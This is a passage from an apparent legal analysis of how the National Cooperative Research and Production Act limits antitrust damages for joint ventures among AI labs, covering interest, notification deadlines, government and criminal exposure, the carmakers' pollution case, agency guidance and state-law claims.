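In return for the loss of triple damages, subsection (d) gives plaintiffs a broader right to interest for the time before judgment. In an ordinary antitrust suit, a court may award this interest only from the day the plaintiff served the complaint, and mainly where a party has delayed the case or acted in bad faith. Under the Act, interest runs from the earliest date for which the plaintiff can establish injury, unless the court finds that unjust.

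The Act sets interest at the rate in section 1961 of title 28, which governs interest on federal judgments after a court enters them. That rate is the average yield on one-year US Treasury securities in the week before the judgment. Read literally, the Act applies a single week's rate to a loss that may be many years old. On a $100 million loss five years before judgment, simple interest would be $500,000 at 0.1 per cent, roughly the yield in 2021, and $25 million at 5 per cent, roughly the yield in 2023.

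It is also unclear whether the interest compounds. Section 1961 compounds interest annually after judgment, but the Act refers only to the "rate" in that section. The difference is small. At 4 per cent for five years, interest on $100 million is about $21.7 million with compounding and $20 million without.

The date from which interest runs can matter more. Customers usually lose money gradually, as they pay each month's bill. If they lost $100 million evenly over the first two years of a five-year period, interest at 4 per cent on each loss from the date it occurred would be about $16 million. Interest on the whole sum from the date of the first loss would be $20 million, which would include interest on money customers had not yet lost. A court could use the exception for unjust awards to avoid that result.

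### Ways to lose the limit

The table lists the events that bring back triple damages. For joint production, members must also keep the main facilities in the United States and meet the Act's nationality condition.

| Event | What loses the limit | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Members engage in excluded conduct | Claims based on that conduct | None. Describing the conduct in a notification does not make it part of a joint venture |
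| Members do something outside the scope of the notification | Claims based on that activity | An additional notification, which helps only against later suits |
| Members file the first notification late | The whole venture | Probably only a new venture under a new agreement |
| The venture does not report a membership change within 90 days | The whole venture, including members who did nothing wrong | Uncertain |
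| A plaintiff sues before the notification takes effect | That plaintiff's claim | None |
| Members withdraw the notification before the government publishes a notice | The whole venture | A new filing, if the original 90 days have not passed |
| A member violates an earlier antitrust order about the same conduct in a joint venture | Claims against that member over the violation | None for past violations |

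#### The first filing

The 90-day period for filing the first notification starts when the parties enter into a written agreement to form the venture. According to the 1984 conference report, courts should determine that date under ordinary contract law. Companies often sign a short document first and a full contract months later. If the short document already binds them to form the venture, the 90 days probably start then, even if their lawyers consider it a draft.

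The Act has no procedure for extending the deadline. The conference report would excuse technical omissions in a filing if the members had made a good-faith effort to comply, but a mistake in the contents is different from a late filing. Members who missed the deadline might sign the same agreement again and file within 90 days of the new signature. A court should be sceptical of that, since otherwise members could always avoid the deadline by signing again. It would be more likely to accept a new agreement for a substantially different project.

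The Justice Department's publication of a notice does not cure a late filing. If the venture gave the Department the wrong signing date, a plaintiff could still prove the right one.

#### The scope of the notification

Members largely decide how to describe their venture. The conference report warned that a filing describing the venture only as research for the companies' mutual benefit would be too vague to count. A narrow description is also risky. If three AI labs notify a venture "to test language models for jailbreaks", a new way of finding jailbreaks should be covered, but a joint project to build a monitor that detects deception probably would not be, even if the same engineers work on it.

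The scope of the single-damages protection depends on the notification itself, not on the short notice in the Federal Register. The notification can contain technical details that the notice leaves out, and Congress exempted those details from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The agencies can release them only in a court or administrative proceeding that protects their confidentiality. A customer that reads the public notice may therefore not know whether it can claim triple damages until it has sued and obtained the full notification.

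The venture can file an additional notification when it starts something new. According to the Justice Department's staff guidance, the filing is due within 90 days of the change. The Act sets that deadline only for changes in membership, and otherwise allows whatever additional notifications "are appropriate" to extend protection. A venture that took 120 days to notify its new monitor project could therefore argue that it was not late, but meeting the department's deadline is much easier than having that argument. Whether or not the new project is protected, the jailbreak testing keeps its single-damages limit under the original notification.

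#### Changes in membership

A venture has 90 days to report a change in its membership. The staff guidance counts both a company's arrival and its departure as changes. According to the conference report, if a venture fails to report a new member within that time, every party loses the protection. Companies that had no part in the omission can therefore face triple damages.

The Act has no provision on whether a late report restores the limit. The members could argue that it should for later suits, because the government and the public then know who belongs to the venture. The text supports the opposite reading, because it requires a report within 90 days "in order to maintain" the protections, and a venture cannot easily maintain protections it has already lost. It is also unclear whether a customer who sues after the lapse can claim triple damages for a loss suffered before it.

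#### Suits filed too early

A notification normally takes effect when the government publishes notice of it. If the government misses its 30-day deadline for publishing, the protection starts when the 30 days end.

Whether a plaintiff can claim triple or single damages depends on when it files its claim, not when the venture acts. Suppose two labs sign an agreement and start joint work on 1 March. They notify the venture on 20 May, within the 90 days, and the notice appears on 12 June. A customer that sues on 10 June over something the labs did in March can claim triple damages. A customer that sues on 15 June over the same conduct can claim only single damages, provided the notification covers that conduct.

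The 90-day filing period is thus only a deadline for qualifying and does not itself protect the venture. Labs that expect complaints should file on the day they sign. Few customers will be able to show a loss within weeks of a research agreement, but a rival that the venture has shut out may be ready to sue almost at once.

### Violating an earlier order

Subsection (f) removes the limit if a defendant's conduct violates an antitrust decree or order that a court or agency issued after 11 October 1984. The order must come from a case that challenged the same conduct as part of a joint venture, so an order against price fixing in another business would not be enough.

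Suppose a court finds that a notified testing venture unreasonably refused to give smaller developers access to its test, and orders the members to provide it. If one member later obstructs access, a developer that loses business can seek triple damages from that member. Members who obeyed the order should keep the limit to single damages, because the subsection refers to "a person defending against a claim". The subsection also appears to cover settlements that a court has entered as decrees, because Congress wrote "any decree or order" without requiring a trial.

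Congress may have had in mind orders like the one from 1969 that barred the American carmakers from conspiring to delay pollution controls. A later violation of that order would not itself have triggered the subsection, because the order dated from before October 1984.

### When the customer is the United States government

Section 4303 names sections 4 and 4C of the Clayton Act but not section 4A, under which the United States sues for its own losses as a buyer. In the current U.S. Code, section 4A provides that the United States "shall recover threefold the damages by it sustained." On the plain text, a federal agency could therefore recover triple damages from a notified venture for conduct that would cost the venture only single damages in a private suit.

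The omission has a historical explanation. During the Second World War, the government sued eighteen defendants over an alleged agreement to fix the price of tyres it had bought. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Cooper Corp.* (1941) that the United States was not a "person" who could use the triple-damages provision. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court described triple damages as a remedy for private injury. Congress responded in 1955 with section 4A, which let the government recover only its actual damages. The American Antitrust Institute (2010), an advocacy group, explained in a letter to the Justice Department that Congress thought the government needed no extra incentive to sue because enforcing antitrust law was already its job.

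When the US Congress passed the Act in 1984, it had no need to mention section 4A, which then provided only for actual damages. In November 1990, Congress tripled those damages by replacing "actual" with "threefold the". It amended section 4303 in 1993 and 2004 but did not add section 4A either time. No court or commentator appears to have addressed the resulting gap.

A venture could argue that Congress forgot to limit the government's damages too. In the 1993 amendments, Congress described the Act's benefit as a "single-damages limitation on civil antitrust liability", without an exception for the government. Justice Department staff likewise tell ventures in their guidance that notification makes them liable for actual instead of triple damages. It would be odd for Congress to promise companies single damages and then leave them exposed to triple damages in suits by the government, a very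 large customer.

The government has the better argument. Subsection (a) applies to a "person" with a claim under section 4, and the United States is not such a person and does not sue under that section. The 1990 amendment also made a substantive change. The American Antitrust Institute quotes a Senate report that criticised the old distinction for ignoring the "tremendous deterrent value" of triple damages, whoever the plaintiff was. To limit the government to single damages, a court would have to add a fourth kind of claim to section 4303, and courts usually leave such additions to Congress.

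The risk depends partly on how often the government sues. The Institute's letter cites the law professor Harry First, who counted 66 cases under section 4A in the 1970s but only five from 1980 to 2009, the last of them in 1994. The Justice Department began using the section again in 2018, when it settled with South Korean companies over fuel for American military bases.

This matters to AI companies because federal agencies buy their services. If an unlawful agreement in a notified venture made an agency overpay by $10 million, the agency could claim $30 million, while a bank with the same loss could claim only $10 million plus interest. The agency would have a weaker claim if it had bought through a reseller, because federal law generally bars indirect purchasers from recovering damages. The Institute cites that rule as one possible reason for the decline in section 4A cases.

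Settling with private customers might not end the government's claim. The Institute reports that some private class actions have included the federal government among the buyers they represent, and that the Justice Department has told the lawyers involved that they may not represent the government. A venture that wants to end all claims over an overcharge would have to settle with the government separately.

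The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which gives it triple damages and civil penalties when someone knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Section 4303 does not limit that statute. A False Claims Act suit usually requires some deception of the government, such as a secretly rigged bid presented as competitive, so an openly notified research venture should seldom face one. But a private whistle-blower can also start such a suit, so the venture's exposure does not depend only on the Justice Department's priorities.

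### Costs and risks that remain

The Act does not prevent class actions, in which one or a few customers sue on behalf of many. These matter most where each customer has lost too little to justify a separate suit. If two million subscribers each overpaid $50, their combined loss would be $100 million. Detrebling makes the case less attractive to the lawyers who finance it, but $100 million is still enough to justify a suit.

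Members must also go through ordinary discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. For an AI lab, this could mean handing over years of internal messages about safety tests and launch plans, usually under a confidentiality order. The limit on damages would not have shortened the seven-year *Addamax* case. Plaintiffs still have four years to bring a federal damages claim, as against any other defendant.

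A winning private plaintiff can still recover its attorney's fees, which do not automatically fall when the damages do. A difficult case can take as many hours when the loss is $5 million as when it is $50 million. In a small case, the members could owe more in fees than in damages.

Section 4C sets separate fee rules for parens patriae suits. A winning state still recovers its fees, but a winning defendant can recover fees from the state only if the court finds that the attorney general acted in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly or for oppressive reasons.

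The most serious remaining risk for a small member is joint and several liability. Each company that took part in a violation is liable for the whole loss, not just the part its own customers suffered, and the plaintiff can collect all of it from any one of them. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a company that pays more than its share has no federal right to make the others contribute. A concrete buyer had sued Texas Industries for price fixing, and Texas Industries wanted its alleged partners to share any damages. The Court decided that neither the antitrust statutes nor judge-made law gave it that right, and left the question to Congress.

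Congress did not create such a right when it passed the Act three years later. But the 2004 law that extended the Act to standards bodies did limit the liability of companies that report a cartel to the Justice Department and cooperate with the victims. They owe only the actual damages attributable to their own sales. Members of a notified venture also owe only single damages, but they remain liable for one another's sales, so in that respect they are worse off than a cooperating price-fixer.

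### A $100 million example

Suppose four AI labs run a notified venture, and a jury finds that part of their joint work unreasonably restrained competition and cost customers $100 million. The conduct was within the scope of the notification and was not excluded. The customers suffered the whole loss on one day, five years before the judgment, and simple interest is 4 per cent a year.

Interest adds $4 million a year, or $20 million in total, so the customers recover $120 million. Without the limit, they would recover $300 million. At $4 million a year, interest would take 50 years to raise the single-damages award to that amount.

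Now suppose one lab settles for $30 million before trial. Federal courts generally multiply damages first and subtract settlements afterwards, so the other three labs owe the following amounts.

| | Single damages | Triple damages |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Interest or trebling | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total award | $120 million | $300 million |
| Settlement by the first lab | −$30 million | −$30 million |
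| Owed by the other three together | $90 million | $270 million |
| Each lab's payment if the three split it evenly | $30 million | $90 million |

With single damages, each of the other three labs pays $30 million after the settlement, the same as in an even split among all four. With triple damages, an even split would have cost each lab $75 million, and the settlement raises that by $15 million, to $90 million, for each remaining lab. This is why defendants in triple-damages cases hurry to settle before their partners do. Single damages reduce that pressure but do not remove it, because a low settlement still leaves the others owing more. If the first lab had settled for only $10 million, the other three would owe $110 million under the Act, or nearly $37 million each.

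Assuming an even split is also optimistic, because the customers could collect the full $90 million from one lab. A small lab that joined mainly for access to better tests could go bankrupt over a violation that mostly benefited its larger partners. The labs can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how to divide a judgment. Such an agreement binds only the labs, so if one could not pay, the customers could still collect its share from the others.

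The example leaves out attorney's fees and any interest a court might add to a triple award. It also subtracts the $30 million settlement from the final total. If the court instead subtracted the settlement from the actual loss before adding interest, the three labs would owe $84 million under the Act rather than $90 million.

It also assumes that the whole loss came from protected conduct. If $40 million of it came from an excluded promise about marketing, the customers would recover $72 million for the protected part, including interest, and $120 million for the excluded part. The total before any settlement would be $192 million, so both sides would have good reason to dispute how much of the loss each kind of conduct caused.

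## Injunctions, criminal prosecution and federal investigations

A notification limits the damages that members of a joint venture may owe, but the federal government can still investigate the members, sue to end their agreement or prosecute them. Customers and rivals can also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Prosecution is very unlikely for protected research. The criminal risk comes from excluded conduct, such as an agreement on prices.

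### Government suits and investigations

In a civil case, the Justice Department asks a federal court for an injunction under the Sherman Act. It does not have to show that anyone lost money, and the four-year limit on damages claims does not apply. Besides forbidding the agreement, the judge can impose requirements like those in past antitrust orders, which have made companies license their patents, give rivals access to a facility and open their files to inspectors. A venture that loses such a case could have to abandon its main project even if it pays no damages.

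The FTC can order a company to stop an unfair method of competition under section 5 of the FTC Act. Violating a final order can cost more than $50,000 a day. The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction, but the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision allowing this does not let the agency recover money for customers.

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers some conduct that section 1 of the Sherman Act does not, because the FTC does not always need to prove an agreement. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts that had described, on a call with investors, the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI lab that suggests a common price increase to its venture partners could face the same charge even if they all refuse.

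The rule of reason still applies to protected conduct in these cases, because section 4302 covers "any action under the antitrust laws". Congress defined those laws to include section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act where it concerns unfair methods of competition.

Either agency can investigate long before it sues. The Justice Department can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify under oath. The FTC has similar powers and can also order companies to report on their business even if it suspects no wrongdoing, as it did in January 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Congress clearly expected the agencies to investigate some notified ventures, because the Act's confidentiality rules cover information they obtain while investigating a venture's "potential violation of the antitrust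 laws".

### Injunctions for private parties and states

Section 16 of the Clayton Act lets anyone threatened with loss from an antitrust violation sue for an injunction. States can also use it, as the Supreme Court held in *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1945). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act's limit on damages does not affect these suits, because the plaintiff is not asking for damages.

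An injunction requires a threatened loss that comes from reduced competition, so a developer cannot stop a venture merely because the venture will produce a better product. If four large labs build the safety test that most business customers come to expect, then refuse to let a smaller developer take it, the smaller developer could ask a court to order access before it loses any customers. If the refusal is protected conduct, the developer would have to win under the rule of reason.

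The Act's rules on attorney's fees also apply to suits for injunctions, so the members pay the smaller developer's lawyers if it wins. A plaintiff with a modest loss may therefore find it worthwhile to sue for an injunction and fees, a risk that companies worried only about damages can overlook.

### Criminal exposure

A violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act is also a felony. The maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. A general sentencing statute allows a larger fine, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

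Suppose two labs in a testing venture secretly agree to charge $12 per million tokens, when competition would have kept the price at $10. If they sell 100 trillion tokens between them, customers overpay by $200 million. Each lab could then face a fine of up to $400 million if the prosecution proves the loss to a jury.

The Act does not bar prosecution, even of a notified venture. The Justice Department brings criminal cases almost entirely over conduct that is illegal per se, mainly price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation. It could in theory prosecute under the rule of reason, because in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Sherman Act was too vague for criminal cases. But it would be harsh to imprison people for misjudging how a court would later weigh the effects of a research agreement. Section 4302 rules out per se treatment of protected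 conduct, so the department would have to break with long practice to prosecute it.

Excluded conduct has no such protection. In *Gypsum*, a case about plasterboard prices, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove criminal intent. But in per se cases, lower courts have generally required proof only that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement, not that it meant to harm customers. A sincere concern for safety would therefore be a weak defence to a charge of price fixing, though it might persuade prosecutors not to bring a doubtful case. They would probably be reluctant to prosecute a safety agreement that labs had announced publicly.

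Members also have a reason to report each other. Under its leniency policy, the Justice Department does not prosecute the first company that confesses to a cartel and meets certain conditions, including cooperation. If managers from four labs fix prices after a meeting about jailbreaks, each lab knows that one of the others may confess first. Customers who later sue for triple damages can use a conviction as initial proof of the violation.

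### The carmakers' pollution case

The closest precedent for a safety venture that went wrong is *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government's 1969 case against the American carmakers. It began with smog in Los Angeles, where a county official asked Ford in 1953 what research it was doing on exhaust fumes. Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* reports that Ford replied that the fumes dispersed quickly and were not a problem. The carmakers then started a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to each other and exchange technical data.

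By 1964 the county's pollution control chief, S. Smith Griswold, was complaining that the programme mainly guaranteed that no manufacturer would "break ranks" and compete. Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, alerted Griswold and the Justice Department to a possible antitrust case. A grand jury investigated for 18 months but returned no indictment. The department's lawyers had wanted a criminal case, but their superiors hesitated, partly because four of the judges who might have heard it strongly opposed criminal penalties in antitrust cases.

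The department filed a civil suit in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. A later appeals decision, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), lists the main agreements that the department alleged. The carmakers had supposedly agreed to:

- develop pollution controls without competing with each other;
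- evaluate outsiders' patents jointly, and insist that an outsider who licensed one of them offer the rest equally good terms;
- install new equipment only on a common date, which they then postponed three times;
- restrict publicity about their research.

One of the devices, a connection that fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine, cost the buyer $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all their 1963 models, but the government claimed that they could have done so a year earlier. The companies denied wrongdoing. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage such cooperation.

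Few buyers would pay more for a cleaner car, but the government argued that a carmaker could profit by inventing a better device and persuading regulators to require it, because its rivals would then have to buy licences. If the companies knew each other's progress, however, the government argued that they could all move at the pace of the slowest. The Ninth Circuit declined to approve or reject this theory, and no other court tested it at a trial on the government's charges.

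#### The settlement and the suits that followed

The parties settled after eight months of negotiation. Several states and cities wanted to force a trial because they could have used a judgment against the carmakers in their own suits for triple damages. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) and refused to let the states and cities join the case. By statute, a consent decree (a court order that the parties negotiate) does not count as initial proof of a violation if it is negotiated before any testimony. However, the judge ordered the Justice Department to preserve the grand jury's evidence, which the states and cities could obtain if they showed good cause.

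States and cities then asked the same court to make the carmakers install pollution controls on cars they had already sold. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), Judge Real assumed that the companies had agreed on some delay but dismissed these claims. He reasoned that an antitrust injunction must restore competition, and the plaintiffs conceded that the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy". He also attributed the smog to the sale of cars rather than to the alleged conspiracy. The appeals court upheld the dismissal. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), it also refused to make the carmakers repay owners who had bought the equipment themselves, because section 16 covers only threatened losses. If AI labs agreed to delay a safety fix, a court could similarly order them to stop the delay, but it would probably not use section 16 to make them repair the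 damage the delay had already caused.

#### How the decree changed

Most of the 1969 decree was permanent, but two of its bans were due to expire after ten years. One barred the carmakers from exchanging unpublished technical information. The other barred most joint statements to regulators about emission standards, because regulators relied on the industry to tell them what was technically possible.

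The Justice Department asked the court to extend both bans. The trial judge refused in 1979, mainly because the energy crisis had made cooperation on engines more urgent. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit told him to reconsider, because he had focused on his own view of the national interest instead of what the parties had agreed. That August, the department agreed to let the bans lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) the court threw out the deal because the department had skipped the public comment procedure for antitrust settlements.

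The parties tried again, and the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the old terms.

| Subject | 1969 decree | 1982 decree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements to delay pollution controls | Banned permanently | Banned for five years |
| Exchanging unpublished technical information | Banned for ten years, except for basic research and some testing | No separate ban |
| Joint statements to regulators | Mostly banned for ten years | Allowed, but members could not agree to withhold their own statements |
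| Free licences for patents covered by the 1955 agreement | Required | Required |

The 1982 decree expressly allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful. It also required the carmakers to send the department copies of certain agreements, including any that restricted publicity about their research.

The decree is weak legal authority because the carmakers admitted nothing and no court found that they had broken the law. It is better evidence of what enforcers will not tolerate. The Reagan administration's Justice Department was willing to drop most limits on sharing information, but it kept the ban on agreements that "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". The Act, which Congress passed two years later, would have protected the carmakers' research but not their agreement on dates, because that agreement restricted what each company produced and sold.

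AI labs that agreed to delay a dangerous model would be delaying the product that creates the danger, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that made their products safer. This gives the labs a better justification, but they would still be replacing several independent decisions about timing with one joint decision.

### The Clean Truck Partnership

A recent FTC investigation also concerned an agreement with a public purpose. Between 2020 and 2023, the California Air Resources Board issued three regulations to cut truck emissions, which required manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks and imposed strict limits on engines. In July 2023 the board signed the Clean Truck Partnership with Daimler Truck, International Motors, PACCAR and Volvo, which together control about 99 per cent of the American heavy-truck market. The companies promised to follow the rules,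 with some changes, even if a court decided that California had no power to impose them.

The FTC investigated whether the companies had violated section 5, as Daimler Truck North America (2025) noted in a letter to the agency. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025 without suing. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) described the antitrust concerns as "obvious", because nearly all the competitors in a market had signed an agreement that limited sales of some products.

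The companies had two possible defences. The state-action doctrine exempts a restraint from antitrust law if a state has clearly adopted it as its own policy and, where private companies carry it out, actively supervises it. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine allows competitors to lobby the government together. The FTC doubted that either defence would work. All four companies had signed one document, so one of them might try to enforce the sales limits against another. Staff called the promise to comply regardless of California's authority the "Dead Hand Provision", because it could bind the companies even after the state lost its legal power, and voters would have no obvious way to change it.

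To end the investigation, each manufacturer promised never to enforce the agreement and to make its own decisions about selling trucks. They also promised not to sign another agreement with a state that includes a dead-hand clause, or one that fixes output or emissions and lets competitors enforce it against each other. Their trade association made similar promises.

The FTC did not decide whether the companies had broken the law, and no court reviewed its reasoning. The companies also had little reason to fight, because Congress and the president had already blocked the California rules that June. The case was also plainly political, and a different commission might well have left the agreement alone. The commission's three members, all Republicans, praised the administration in their statement, and E&E News' *Truck-makers vow to shun California emission deals after FTC probe* described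 the settlement as undercutting California's authority.

AI labs should still take the objections seriously. If California and several labs signed a joint agreement to limit training, the state's signature would not necessarily protect the labs from antitrust law. A regulation that the state imposed and enforced would be much safer.

### Agency guidance and AI companies

In the collaboration guidelines they published in 2000, the agencies set out a safety zone for research collaborations. They said they would not ordinarily challenge one over its effect on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A second safety zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se. A venture of all the leading AI labs would probably have failed both tests,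 but two smaller labs could have relied on them.

Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, voted against withdrawing the guidelines in December 2024, when he was a commissioner. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, responded to the agencies' February 2026 request for comments with a submission mainly about AI, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). He asked the agencies to state that they would ordinarily not challenge AI research ventures, joint safety tests or shared methods for preventing misuse. He argued that uncertainty is especially harmful in new industries, because companies may abandon useful projects that nobody else will attempt. But he would not protect bare agreements on output, or safety measures that are a pretext for a cartel. His proposals would help with joint testing much more than with a joint slowdown.

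The agencies were still revising their guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should contain. Several wanted the old safe harbours back. One said the case law on sharing information had become less clear since the agencies withdrew their guidance.

Officials have been much less receptive to AI companies that want an exemption. On 15 September 2026, a week after Anthropic's chief executive asked for rivals to be allowed to slow down together, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and noted that President Trump would set AI policy.

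The criticism continued in October, when Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is a barrier that keeps competitors out, and the accusation was that leading labs would use safety to protect their position.

These remarks do not change the law. They also concern an exemption for conduct that might otherwise be illegal, so they reveal little about how the agencies would treat an ordinary testing venture. Outside experts were more open to safety cooperation but not to an exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November, most opposed formal protection but welcomed clearer guidance. A lab planning a joint slowdown should still assume that federal enforcers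 will initially be sceptical of its motives.

### Business review letters

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. They describe the plan in writing and supply the documents the department requests. The department can then say that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, warn that it might, or decline to give a view. It reviews only proposed conduct, so companies have to ask before they begin. The pump makers' research venture got its clearance through this procedure in 1985.

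A favourable letter describes the department's intentions on the day it is written, and the department remains free to sue later. According to its regulation on these letters, however, the department has never brought a criminal case after issuing one if the company had disclosed everything. That record is probably the most valuable part of the procedure for executives worried about prison.

A business review letter from the Justice Department does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general, foreign authorities, private plaintiffs or the courts, though a judge may find its reasoning persuasive. It also does not limit damages, so a venture that has one still needs to file a notification to limit them. Section 4305(g) bars evidence of what the agencies did with a notification but does not mention business review letters, so members could probably offer one as evidence.

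The department's position can also change under a new administration. In 2015 it sent a letter to the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, saying that it did not intend to challenge the association's new patent policy. In 2020, under another president, the department published a supplement that criticised the earlier analysis and said people had mistaken the letter for an endorsement.

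The FTC offers advisory opinions, which can give somewhat firmer protection. If the commission itself issues the opinion, it will not proceed against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped the conduct promptly when the commission withdrew the opinion. The commission does not make this promise for opinions issued by its staff.

Either procedure covers only the plan that the companies describe. If three labs get a favourable letter about joint jailbreak tests and later agree to hold back any model that fails, the letter does not cover the new promise. If the labs sign a binding contract before the department replies, the 90 days for filing their notification may run out while they wait. They could avoid this by submitting an unsigned draft. The department normally publishes the request and its reply, so rivals and customers will learn about the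 plan.

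## Claims under state antitrust law

Nearly every state has its own antitrust law, and the Act limits only some of the remedies available under those laws. Courts must judge protected conduct under the rule of reason, and a notified venture owes no more than actual damages. But customers who cannot claim damages under federal law can often claim them under state law, and state attorneys general can seek penalties and injunctions that the cap on damages probably does not affect. States have already sued companies over output limits that the companies defended on environmental grounds.

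### What Congress overrode

Two sections of the Act, both in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, override state law. Section 4302 bars per se treatment under "any State law similar to the antitrust laws". Section 4303(c) limits recovery under state laws "providing damages for conduct similar to that forbidden by the antitrust laws". A state therefore cannot judge protected research more strictly than a federal court could, and a plaintiff cannot avoid either section by suing in state court.

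If a California business loses $100,000 because a notified venture unreasonably restrained competition, it could normally recover $300,000 under the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute. If the National Cooperative Research and Production Act's limit on damages applies, the business can recover at most $100,000 plus interest, costs and attorney's fees.

If state law would not give the business any interest, the venture could argue that subsection (c) only caps recovery and so adds none. The business probably has the better argument, because subsection (d) requires interest and makes no exception for state claims.

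Neither section covers excluded conduct, so if the venture's members also fixed prices, customers in California could rely on the state's own per se rule and collect triple damages.

### Indirect purchasers

In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), the state of Illinois and about 700 local governments alleged that manufacturers had fixed the price of concrete blocks. Contractors had bought the blocks, and the governments had paid for the finished buildings. The Supreme Court held that such indirect purchasers generally cannot recover damages under federal antitrust law.

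In *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), the Court had allowed a direct purchaser to recover the whole overcharge even if it had passed some of that on to its own customers. The Court worried that if those customers could sue as well, the defendant might pay the passed-on amount twice. Courts would also have to work out how much of the overcharge each buyer in the chain had absorbed.

In *California v. ARC America* (1989), four states claimed a share of settlements with cement producers, partly under state laws that let indirect purchasers recover damages. The lower courts held that federal law preempted, or overrode, those state laws. The Supreme Court reversed because a state may impose more liability than federal law does. Most states, including California and New York, now allow at least some indirect purchasers to recover damages.

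Claims by indirect purchasers could be large for AI companies, because many people use models through another company's product. For example, a hospital that buys medical software from a company that pays a lab for model access is an indirect purchaser, even if most of what the hospital pays for is the model's output. The software company is the direct purchaser.

Suppose three labs in a notified venture unlawfully overcharge a software company by $10 million. The company absorbs $3 million and recovers the other $7 million by raising its prices to customers in California. The amounts below exclude interest and fees.

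| Plaintiff | Law | Recovery with the Act's limit | Recovery without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Federal | $10 million | $30 million |
| Its customers | California | $7 million | $21 million |
| Total | | $17 million | $51 million |

Even with the limit, the labs pay $7 million more than the overcharge, although no damages are tripled. This is because Section 4303 limits each plaintiff to its own actual damages but does not cap the total for all plaintiffs.

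The labs could argue that the software company's "actual damages" are only the $3 million it absorbed. That is the natural meaning of the words, but *Hanover Shoe* interpreted very similar language in the Clayton Act to include the whole overcharge. A court would probably assume that Congress knew of that decision when it passed the Act.

State law offers defendants some help if the software company also sues under it. New York lets defendants reduce a direct purchaser's damages by proving that the purchaser passed the overcharge on to others who can recover it. The California Supreme Court generally rejected that defence in *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010), but allowed for it where buyers at several levels sue and the defendant might pay twice. Neither rule reduces the software company's federal claim. A 2005 federal statute lets defendants move most large class actions into federal court, where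 one judge can at least coordinate the claims.

An alleged agreement to slow production can also lead to such suits. Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports that in 2026 a federal judge in New Mexico let the core of a proposed class action proceed and dismissed only a handful of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The plaintiffs, who include consumers, businesses and local governments, accuse oil companies of agreeing to slow shale production to raise prices.

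### Civil penalties

Section 4303(c) limits what someone can recover under a law "providing damages". The limit probably does not cover civil penalties, which are not damages in the ordinary sense because they punish the defendant and the state need not show that anybody lost money. A venture could argue, with some force, that Congress wanted to remove the threat of ventures paying much more than the harm they cause, and that a large penalty restores that threat. But courts are usually reluctant to extend a federal limit on state power beyond its words. The rule of reason still helps the venture, since the state would first have to prove that protected conduct was unreasonable.

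California raised its antitrust penalties in a 2025 law, SB 763. The maximum criminal fine under the Cartwright Act rose from $1 million to $6 million for a company and from $250,000 to $1 million for an individual (Crowell & Moring, *California Increases Antitrust Penalties*, 2025). The law also lets the attorney general or a district attorney seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Approves Higher Penalties Under California Antitrust Law* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general had argued that the old amounts were too small to deter companies. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cook-Milligan and Bovia, *California Strengthens Its Antitrust Law with Stiffer Penalties*, 2025).

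Prosecutors can add penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law, and Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* puts these at $2,500 per violation. Under New York's Donnelly Act, the attorney general can seek either a criminal fine or a civil penalty, each up to $1 million for a company and $100,000 for an individual. The Donnelly Act has no small penalty for each customer comparable to California's.

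#### What counts as a violation

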